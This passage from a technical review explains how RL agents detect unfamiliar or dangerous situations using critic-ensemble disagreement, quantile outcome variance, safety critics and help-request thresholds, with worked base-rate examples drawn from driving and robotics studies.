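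Charpentier and colleagues made the most drastic change, replacing every observation with random numbers. They tested on CartPole, LunarLander and Acrobot (a two-part arm that has to swing up to a given height). Their ensemble had 80 separate Q-networks, and their dropout network ran 80 times per input.

Charpentier and colleagues also tested two methods that measure how close an input is to the training data. *Deep kernel learning* compares the network's internal representation of the input with a set of learned reference points. *PostNet* estimates how densely the training data cover the region around that representation. The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions about the network, both methods give high uncertainty for inputs extremely far from the data.

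Both achieved very high AUCs, but the ensemble and dropout did poorly. In a separate CartPole test, ensembles of 10, 20, 40 and 80 networks gave similar results, so the poor detection was not simply due to having too few networks.

The poor result is surprising because the ensemble should be able to distinguish the noise from ordinary balancing easily. A CartPole episode ends when the pole tilts by more than 15°, or 0.26 radians. The random numbers had a standard deviation of 1, so about 79% of the noise observations had the pole beyond this limit.

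This is hard to reconcile with Sedlmeier and colleagues' results, since both groups used LunarLander and a moved landing pad seems a smaller change than pure noise. Priors and random subsets of the data cannot fully explain the difference, because UBOOD also detected changes with an ensemble that had neither. The studies differ in other ways, such as training loss and amount of training. In the 2019 grid test, the ensemble's uncertainty fell as the agent collected more data, but in Charpentier and colleagues' experiments it rose or failed to settle.

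The cosine priors that Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested on regression datasets might do better, but that test doesn't show they would have detected the noise in these control tasks.

### Unfamiliar states and unfamiliar actions

These four studies mainly test whether an ensemble recognises an unfamiliar state or environment. Sedlmeier and colleagues calculated the uncertainty of the chosen action, but labelled each example unfamiliar if it came from a changed version of the task. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro labelled observations the same way, and Charpentier and colleagues compared whole episodes of noise with ordinary episodes.

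A detector of unfamiliar states can make a car slow down in its first snowfall. But if the spread is high for every action, it doesn't help the car choose between braking and steering. Using spread to reject individual actions requires evidence that it separates familiar from unfamiliar actions in the same state. An and colleagues' comparison of recorded and random actions comes closer to providing that evidence, but it was an easy test.

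In a further test, Charpentier and colleagues disturbed the agent's actions by scaling the force on the CartPole cart or, in the other tasks, replacing chosen actions with random ones. They found this the hardest type of change to handle, and none of the four methods had a theoretical guarantee for it. The disturbance happened after the agent chose its action, so the critics could detect it only through the states that followed.

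### From unfamiliarity to falling returns

UBOOD's tests also provide some evidence that disagreement can help detect failure. As Sedlmeier and colleagues changed the grid more, the ensemble's uncertainty rose and the agent's return fell. The same happened in LunarLander. With dropout, uncertainty fell sharply between the second and third changes to the grid, even though the return also fell.

These are averages for each version of the task, so they show that the agent was more uncertain in the versions where it performed worse, but not that it was more uncertain in the episodes that failed. If uncertainty and failures both rise as the landing pad moves further, the two averages will rise together even if uncertainty is just as high in good landings as in crashes on the same pad.

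### Lava in a gridworld

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton and colleagues (2019) tested for dangerous failures more directly. They trained agents on a limited number of environments, then tested them without further learning on new environments of the same kind. Even agents that performed perfectly in training could fail dangerously in the new ones.

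In the simpler task, an agent had to reach a goal in a grid without stepping into lava. Kenton and colleagues trained nine deep Q-networks and chose the action with the highest mean Q-value. In one example, one network gave its highest Q-value to stepping left into the lava, but the mean favoured another action.

They also trained a *blocker*, a separate classifier that estimated the probability that an action would be catastrophic and stopped the action if that probability was above 50%. These changes reduced the number of catastrophes, even after training on only a few environments, and did not reduce the share of grids that the agent solved.

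The ensemble helped because averaging the Q-values corrects mistakes that only a few networks make. The agent didn't use the spread of the Q-values. If all nine networks had given stepping into the lava the highest Q-value, it would also have had the highest mean.

### One-step and ten-step warnings in CoinRun

Kenton and colleagues trained five agents on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. They used PPO, which improves a policy directly and uses a value network to guide its updates. Averaging the agents did not significantly reduce the number of catastrophes.

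OATML (2019), the Oxford group that summarised the work, suspects that averaging made the agent's behaviour less consistent from one step to the next. A jump can take about five steps to end in lava, and the agent cannot change course in the air. Two agents might each have a safe plan, one to jump early and the other late, but switching between their plans could lead to a jump at the wrong moment.

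The researchers then asked whether the ensemble could predict a catastrophe early enough to request human help. Their warning score was

U = αμ + βσ

where μ is the mean of the five value estimates, σ is their spread, and α and β are adjustable weights. If α = −1 and β is positive, U is the negative of the lower confidence bound with λ = β. A state then gets a high warning score if its value is low, if the agents disagree about it, or both. The score can therefore flag familiar dangers, like the lorry at the junction, that spread alone would miss.

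The CoinRun networks estimate *state values* (the expected return from a state if the agent follows its policy), while the gridworld networks estimate Q-values. A state value does not depend on the action the agent is considering, so the score can help detect a dangerous situation but cannot show whether jumping is safer than waiting. As in SUNRISE, part of the spread may also reflect differences between the five agents' policies.

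Kenton and colleagues ran agents trained on 10 or 200 levels once on each of 1,000 test levels. They compared predictions of a catastrophe within one step and within ten steps, using scores with and without the spread. The results below are for agents that used the ensemble's mean to choose actions.

| Training levels | Catastrophe within 1 step | Catastrophe within 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Adding spread clearly improved prediction | Adding spread helped less |
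| 200 | Adding spread helped less | One-step warnings remained easier |

Spread therefore helped most when the agents had seen few levels and the catastrophe was one step away. This fits the idea that spread measures unfamiliarity. With 200 training levels, new levels probably contain fewer unfamiliar situations, and the mean may already identify most of the dangerous states.

The timing limits how useful the warning is. If a jump into lava takes five steps, a one-step warning comes when the agent is already in the air and nobody can change its path. A person would need the warning before the jump, and spread was less helpful for earlier predictions. Spread could still be useful for dangers the agent can avoid at the last moment, such as walking into lava in the gridworld.

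The test also compares spread only with the mean value. A classifier trained on past catastrophes, like the gridworld blocker, might predict danger better than either, but it needs examples of catastrophes, while an ensemble's spread can be computed without them.

### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate alarm can be wrong most of the time if failures are rare. Suppose a failure is imminent in 1 of every 1,000 steps, and the alarm detects 90% of these cases. It also sounds by mistake in 5% of the other steps. In 100,000 steps:

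- 100 steps come just before a failure, and the alarm sounds in 90 of them
- 99,900 steps are safe, and the alarm sounds in 4,995 of them

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (about 1.8%) are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

The proportion of real alarms depends heavily on how common failures are, even if the detector itself does not change.

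| Steps that come just before a failure | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.18% |

AUC does not reveal this problem because it compares positive and negative cases one pair at a time, regardless of how rare the positive cases are. If the warning scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the alarm in this example has an AUC of about 0.98, higher than any average AUC in Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's benchmark.

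The ensemble's average AUC for the longer CartPole pole was 0.883. Under the same assumption, a failure alarm with that AUC would need a false-alarm rate of 34% to catch 90% of the steps that come before a failure. If one step in 1,000 came before a failure, only about one alarm in 380 would be correct. The benchmark tested how well the ensemble detected unfamiliar situations, so its AUC for predicting failures could be different.

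With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a car that made four decisions a second, like the truck at the intersection, would have about 12 false alarms a minute. It would also come close to failing about once every four minutes, which is far too often for a car on a public road. At a lower, more realistic failure rate, an even smaller share of the alarms would be real.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the alarm does. Suppose slowing down loses 1 point and always prevents a collision that would lose 100. If the alarm is right 1.8% of the time, slowing down saves an average of 1.8 points per alarm, so it is worthwhile. If the alarm calls a human operator instead, and each call loses 5 points, the calls lose more than they save. People may also stop paying attention to an alarm that is wrong 98% of the time, which would make it even less useful.

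### Help requests from a vision-language-action model

Newer robots often use a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models can choose actions without estimating Q-values, so there may be no critics to compare. Researchers can instead measure the uncertainty in the model's output.

Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, did this with π₀-FAST, a model that produces movements as a sequence of *tokens*, or short codes. For each token, they calculated four measures from the model's output:

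- the entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible tokens
- the negative log-probability of the chosen token
- an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty
- an estimate of epistemic uncertainty

All four measures come from a single network. The epistemic estimate is low when the model's raw scores for the leading tokens are high, so it differs from the spread of an ensemble.

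Karli and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict from these measures whether the robot needed help. One version learned from step-by-step labels, in which an expert marked a step as "needs help" if the robot's action did not contribute to the task. The other learned only from whether each episode succeeded or failed. They compared both with a simpler method, a threshold on entropy.

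The real-robot tasks took place in a toy kitchen and included lifting a carrot and putting corn in a pot. The table gives the average number of help requests per episode. Its last two columns use the base-rate calculation to convert these averages into the share of all requests that would come from episodes that fail.

| Method | Requests per successful episode | Requests per failed episode | Share from failures if 10% of episodes fail | Share from failures if 1% fail |
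|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy threshold | 0.46 | 1.72 | 29% | 4% |
| Trained on step labels | 0.71 | 7.06 | 52% | 9% |
| Trained on episode outcomes | 0.12 | 1.57 | 59% | 11% |

The version trained on step labels triggered help requests in 47% of the steps in failed episodes and 5% of the steps in successful ones. The version trained on outcomes triggered them much less often in both, so it would interrupt a person less but also miss more of the robot's mistakes.

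In *INSIGHT*, Karli and colleagues found that changes in uncertainty over a sequence of tokens predicted the need for help much better than a single score for the whole sequence. A similar approach might work for critic ensembles. In CoinRun, for example, a detector could learn from how the value estimates and their spread change in the steps before a jump, instead of comparing one value of U with a threshold. Training the detector would require examples of failures, and we can't tell from the *INSIGHT* results whether critic spread contains enough early information for this to work.

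The step labels also measure progress rather than danger. Under this definition, a robot that stops moving needs help even if it is harmless, and one that quickly puts a pot in the sink may count as making progress even if someone's hand is in the way.

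## Dangers that critics agree on, and signals that can be added

An alarm based only on critic disagreement misses dangerous actions on which the critics agree and goes off for harmless, unfamiliar actions. Researchers have tried to reduce both errors by adding other signals, such as how much an action's outcome varies or how likely the action is to break a safety rule.

### How a dangerous action gets a low spread

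At the junction, critics could agree about a dangerous action for any of these reasons:

- *The harm is well known.* The car has often pulled out in front of a lorry in simulation, and every critic values this at about −8.
- *The outcome is random but well sampled.* After a million blind crossings, the critics agree that crossing is worth 17.6, although 2% of crossings end in a collision.
- *The reward omits the harm.* The designer penalised collisions with cars but not with cyclists, so the critics agree on a high value for squeezing past a cyclist.
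- *All the critics make the same mistake.* Floodwater on the road looks like wet asphalt to the camera. The critics value driving on wet asphalt at about 10, so they also value driving into the flood at about 10.
- *Training favours mistakes on which the critics agree.* The actor compares many paths across the gravel verge and settles on one that every critic overrates by about the same amount.

The reverse error is *harmless novelty*. If a road crew repaints the lane markings in a new colour, the critics may disagree about every action, even though the road is as safe as before.

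### Mistakes that all the critics share

An ensemble protects well against an error in a single critic. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) describes this protection when one Q-function wrongly rates an unseen action highly. At the flood, however, the mean and the minimum are both too high and the spread is close to zero. Rescaling the spread, as *UNIQ* does, would not make the flood stand out.

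*Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that such errors could arise in datasets that mix several objectives, where value errors may spread because critics generalise too far from one region of states and actions to another.

One remedy is to give the critics fixed random priors so that they generalise differently. Cosine priors, which are one example, improved the detection of unfamiliar points in Diaz-Bone and colleagues' regression tests. Another remedy is to measure familiarity with a separate model, as Wang and colleagues do. Neither helps if the flood and wet asphalt produce identical camera images, because the input is then familiar.

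Training the actor on a lower confidence bound may make the critics' shared mistakes more common among the actions it chooses. *Real-Time Diffusion Policies for Games* (2025) trains its policy on either the ensemble mean or this bound. Subtracting the spread from the mean removes many of the overrated unfamiliar actions that An and colleagues warn about, but it leaves the mistakes on which the critics agree. This is an inference from the training objective, not an experimental result.

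Suppose 1,000 paths cross the verge, all of them bad, and the five critics' estimates for each path are independent Gaussian draws with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4.7. By chance, about six paths would have a measured spread below 1. Two or three of those would also have a lower bound above 9.86, the bound for slowing down, so the actor could learn one of them without ever triggering an alarm set at a spread of 1.

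*Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) reports that unfamiliar actions have more variable estimates in practice. That supports using the spread, but a trained actor does not choose unfamiliar actions at random. A direct test would compare the critics' errors on the actor's chosen actions with their errors on other actions that have the same spread. A designer could also use some critics only for the alarm, not for training the actor. This should weaken the selection effect, although critics that learn from the same data could still share errors.

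### Measuring variable outcomes with quantiles

Hoel and colleagues' 2021 method, Ensemble Quantile Networks (EQN), adds a measure of how random an action's outcomes are. It uses ten networks, each with its own fixed random prior, to estimate quantiles of the return. Z_{k,τ}(s, a) is network k's estimate of the τ-quantile, and low values of τ correspond to the worst outcomes.

For the action with the highest mean, the trained agent computes two variances:

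- *Outcome variance* is Var_τ[E_k(Z_{k,τ})], the variance across quantiles after averaging over networks, as in Clements and colleagues' method.
- *Disagreement* is Var_k[E_τ(Z_{k,τ})]. The agent averages each network's quantiles to get a Q-value, then takes the variance across networks.

If either exceeds its limit, the agent uses the fallback.

Hoel and colleagues showed why outcome variance matters using the example of a truck approaching an intersection at 15 m/s, where traffic was sparse and buildings hid the side roads. The reward was 10 for crossing and −10 for a collision or near miss. An agent that used a single quantile network and maximised the expected return drove through at full speed and collided in 10.8% of episodes. The network's lowest quantiles included the collision, but the agent's policy did not use this estimate of the danger.

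The discount factor of 0.95 per second helps explain this policy. If 89.2% of crossings earn 10 and 10.8% earn −10, the average is 7.8. A safe crossing that takes 8.2 seconds longer earns only 10 × 0.95^8.2 = 6.6, ignoring near misses. When the researchers trained the agent to maximise the average of its worst half of outcomes instead, collisions fell to 0.1% and the average crossing time rose from 15.8 to 24.0 seconds.

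In dense traffic, they tested EQN with different limits on the two standard deviations.

| Limit on outcomes | Limit on disagreement | Collisions | Crossing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.9% | 32.0 |
| 3 | None | 0.6% | 33.8 |
| 2 | None | 0.5% | 38.4 |
| 1.5 | None | 0.3% | 47.2 |
| 1 | None | 0.0% | 71.1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.0% | 48.9 |

The last two settings eliminated collisions in the test, but using both limits added far less time than tightening the outcome limit alone. This is good evidence that the signals complement each other, at least in this simulator. The crossing cars ignored the truck, which made collisions more common than normal.

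A designer can change these limits after training, but changing the fraction of worst outcomes whose returns the agent maximises requires retraining, because the quantiles describe the returns of one policy. EQN took 96 hours to train on a desktop computer, compared with 12 hours for an ordinary deep Q-network.

### Asking an expert when quantile estimates disagree

Two networks can predict the same average return for an action but different worst outcomes. Suppose one predicts a return of 2 or 18 with equal probability, while the other predicts a return of 10 with certainty. Both Q-values are 10, so EQN's disagreement is zero.

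Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, tested two measures that detect this difference. They trained a simulated car whose network has several output heads, each of which estimates quantiles. The car could request expert advice during training.

Their *Wasserstein* measure compares two heads, h and h′, at each of N_τ quantiles:

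W(h, h′) = (1/N_τ) Σ |Z_τ^h − Z_τ^h′|

In the example, this is (|2 − 10| + |18 − 10|)/2 = 8. The agent averages the distance over all pairs of heads and then over all actions.

The other measure uses the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of returns:

U = (1/A) Σ_a Var_h[CVaR_α^h(s, a)]

Here A is the number of actions. With α = 0.5, the two heads' tail values are 2 and 10, which have a variance of 16.

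Both measures average over actions, so they can show that a situation is unfamiliar but cannot distinguish slowing down from driving over the verge. Abouelazm and colleagues chose this because they define epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge about the whole state. They measure the randomness of outcomes only for the action the agent intends to take, as the variance of its lowest quantiles. Unusually good outcomes therefore do not count as risk, whereas in EQN they do.

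The best version of the timing rule works as follows:

1. The agent keeps a moving window of recent scores for each kind of uncertainty and sets each threshold at a fixed percentile of its window.
2. If either score exceeds its threshold, the agent follows the expert for five steps.
3. It then acts on its own for at least five steps before it can ask again.

An optional rule ends the advice early if the agent's own action probably has a better tail value than the expert's. The required probability falls with each step of advice.

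The researchers tested the agents at simulated intersections without traffic signals, on three layouts that did not occur in training. The expert was the simulator's rule-based driver, which was available only during training. The advice budget in these runs was 50% of training steps.

| Training method | Success, 75% traffic density | Success, full density |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 67.0% | 55.3% |
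| Tail values, one step of advice | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| Tail values, five steps | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| Wasserstein, five steps | 72.6% | 57.8% |
| Wasserstein, ten steps | 67.9% | 60.6% |

The standard deviations were about 3 to 7 percentage points, and each method had only three training runs, so the results do not clearly favour either measure. Asking for one step of advice when uncertain brought no clear gain. None of the comparisons used five-step advice at random times, which would have shown how much the uncertainty scores contributed. More advice did not always help. With a budget of 75%, success with tail values fell to 64.2% and 47.1%.

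Abouelazm and colleagues also tested an alarm after training. The car braked to a stop when its outcome uncertainty exceeded the 90th percentile of values from a validation set. With tail-value training, the alarm raised success rates to 76.1% and 67.2%. The alarm was based on randomness in outcomes, not disagreement between heads, so these results do not show that disagreement would work as an alarm after training.

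### A separate critic for safety violations

None of these signals helps with the cyclist if the reward omits the harm, because the quantiles describe that same reward. A designer can instead train a critic on a direct record of harm. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) did this for robots that had to reach a goal without breaking a constraint, for example by touching an obstacle.

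Each state has a label c, which is 1 if the state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. A violation ends the episode. The safety critic learns towards

c + (1 − c)γ_risk Q_risk(s′, a′)

With γ_risk = 1, this critic estimates the probability that a violation will ever occur. With a lower value, later violations count for less.

A *task policy* proposes actions that earn reward. If the safety critic's estimate for the proposed action exceeds a threshold ε, a *recovery policy* instead chooses an action meant to lower that estimate. Together, γ_risk and ε determine how early the warning comes. In one navigation task, γ_risk was 0.8 and ε was 0.3, so a violation certain in five steps scores 0.8⁵ = 0.33 and triggers recovery, while one certain in six steps scores 0.26 and does not.

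The critic has to be trained on examples of harm. The researchers supplied 20,000 recorded steps, 363 of which contained violations, before training a robot to pull out a block without toppling others. The method still worked well with 1,000 steps. For cyclists, such examples would have to come from a simulator or from accident records.

Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to violations. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method's in simulation and 3 times higher on a surgical robot. They also recorded whether the recovery policy was already active when a violation occurred. If it was, the critic had detected the danger but the robot had failed to avoid it.

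| Task | Violations with recovery active: learned recovery actions | Violations with recovery active: planned recovery actions |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Pulling out a block | 95% | 98% |
| Same, with a moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Maze, from images | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot, from images | 0% | Not tested |

In the maze and the basic block task, better recovery actions or earlier warnings would have helped most. On the surgical robot, the critic gave no warning before any of the violations. A critic trained to predict the right harm can still be wrong, particularly when it must estimate danger from images.

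### Separate tests for novelty and failure

An estimate of the chance of failure is most reliable near its training data, and a novelty signal can miss familiar situations that often lead to failure. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) combines the two signals for robots that learn by imitating a person.

The robot asks a person for help if either its novelty score or its risk score is too high. The novelty score is the variance of the actions proposed by five policies, each trained on a different resample of the demonstrations, so it measures disagreement among policies rather than critics. The risk score is 1 minus a critic's estimate of the discounted probability that the robot will complete its task. The robot regains control only when its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk score is below its usual median.

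The main test was to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. A ring wedged against the peg can look familiar and still lead to failure, so novelty alone may not trigger a request for help. Hoque and colleagues also note that a gripper moving through empty space can differ greatly from what a person would do without causing a problem.

To limit unnecessary requests, a person sets how often the robot may ask for help. With a budget of 1%, the novelty and risk thresholds are each the 99th percentile of that score in states the robot has visited. The actual rates were 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk. This limits the person's workload, but the robot still can't tell which unfamiliar situations are harmless.

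| Requests triggered by | Success without help | Success with help | Human actions per successful training episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty or risk | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 43.6 |
| Novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 7.8 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 35.1 |

The combination did best, but part of its advantage without help may come from learning from more human actions. With help, the test was too small to distinguish 20 successes from 18. The gap between 20 and 12 is better evidence that the risk score alone missed situations where the robot needed help.

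In another test, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with 7.9 interventions. With the best alternatives, they completed 5.1 tasks with at least 10 interventions.

### Combining the signals for four actions

The car at the junction can now require each action to have a mean value of at least 0, an outcome standard deviation of at most 5 and a critic spread of at most 1. The table adds crossing blind to the actions in the five-critic example. Crossing blind earns either 20 or −100, so its outcome standard deviation is 120 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 16.8. The other outcome figures are illustrative.

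| Action | Mean | Outcome standard deviation | Critic spread | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 10 | 1 | 0.14 | Allow |
| Drive over the verge | 10 | 3 | 4.7 | Refuse because it is unfamiliar |
| Pull out in front of the lorry | −8 | 1 | 0.09 | Refuse because its value is low |
| Cross blind | 17.6 | 16.8 | 0.2 | Refuse because its outcome varies too much |

Each of the three refused actions fails exactly one test. Without the outcome test, the car would cross blind because that action has the highest mean. Without the spread test, using the verge would tie with slowing down. Without the minimum value, whenever the car could not slow down, it would pull out in front of the lorry instead of using the fallback or asking for help.

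A designer could also combine the numbers into one score, as Kenton and colleagues did with value and spread in their warning score. Suppose the score is the mean minus the spread minus a multiple of the outcome standard deviation. With a multiple of 0.5, slowing down scores 9.4 and crossing blind scores 9.0. With 0.4, crossing blind scores higher, at 10.7 to 9.5. Separate limits prevent a high mean from outweighing a danger, but they still have to suit the task and its reward scale.

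Squeezing past the cyclist would pass all three tests. A safety critic could add a fourth test if its training data include cyclists and label collisions with them as violations.

### Failures that no combination catches

*Harm missing from the training data.* If an action causes an accident once in 10,000 attempts and the training data contain 1,000 attempts, the data have about a 90% chance of including no accident. Every critic can then agree that the action is safe, and the quantiles and the safety critic have no accident to learn from either.

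Outcome variance computed from quantiles can miss even a harm that occurred in training. Hoel and colleagues used 32 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest at about 3%. If those quantiles were exact, they would not reflect a collision that happens in 2% of crossings, and the estimated outcome variance of crossing blind would be zero. More quantiles in the lower tail would help with this case, but not with an accident that never occurred in training.

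Critics can agree on a dangerous action when nobody has defined the harm it causes. If neither the reward nor the constraint labels cover cyclists, a collision with one does not affect any of the scores. More data of the same kind would only make the critics agree more closely.

Sensors cannot distinguish some dangers from safe conditions. If floodwater produces the same camera image as wet asphalt, any model that uses only the camera will give both the same score. Detecting the floodwater requires new information, such as a water sensor reading or a flood warning.

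An actor trained to keep the ensemble's spread, the outcome variance and the safety score low may find actions for which all three are wrongly low. This inference extends the one about lower confidence bounds. Combining more signals does not remove the problem if training optimises against all of them.

Even an accurate warning must come while the agent still has a safe action left. In Recovery RL's block task, almost all violations happened after the recovery policy had taken over.
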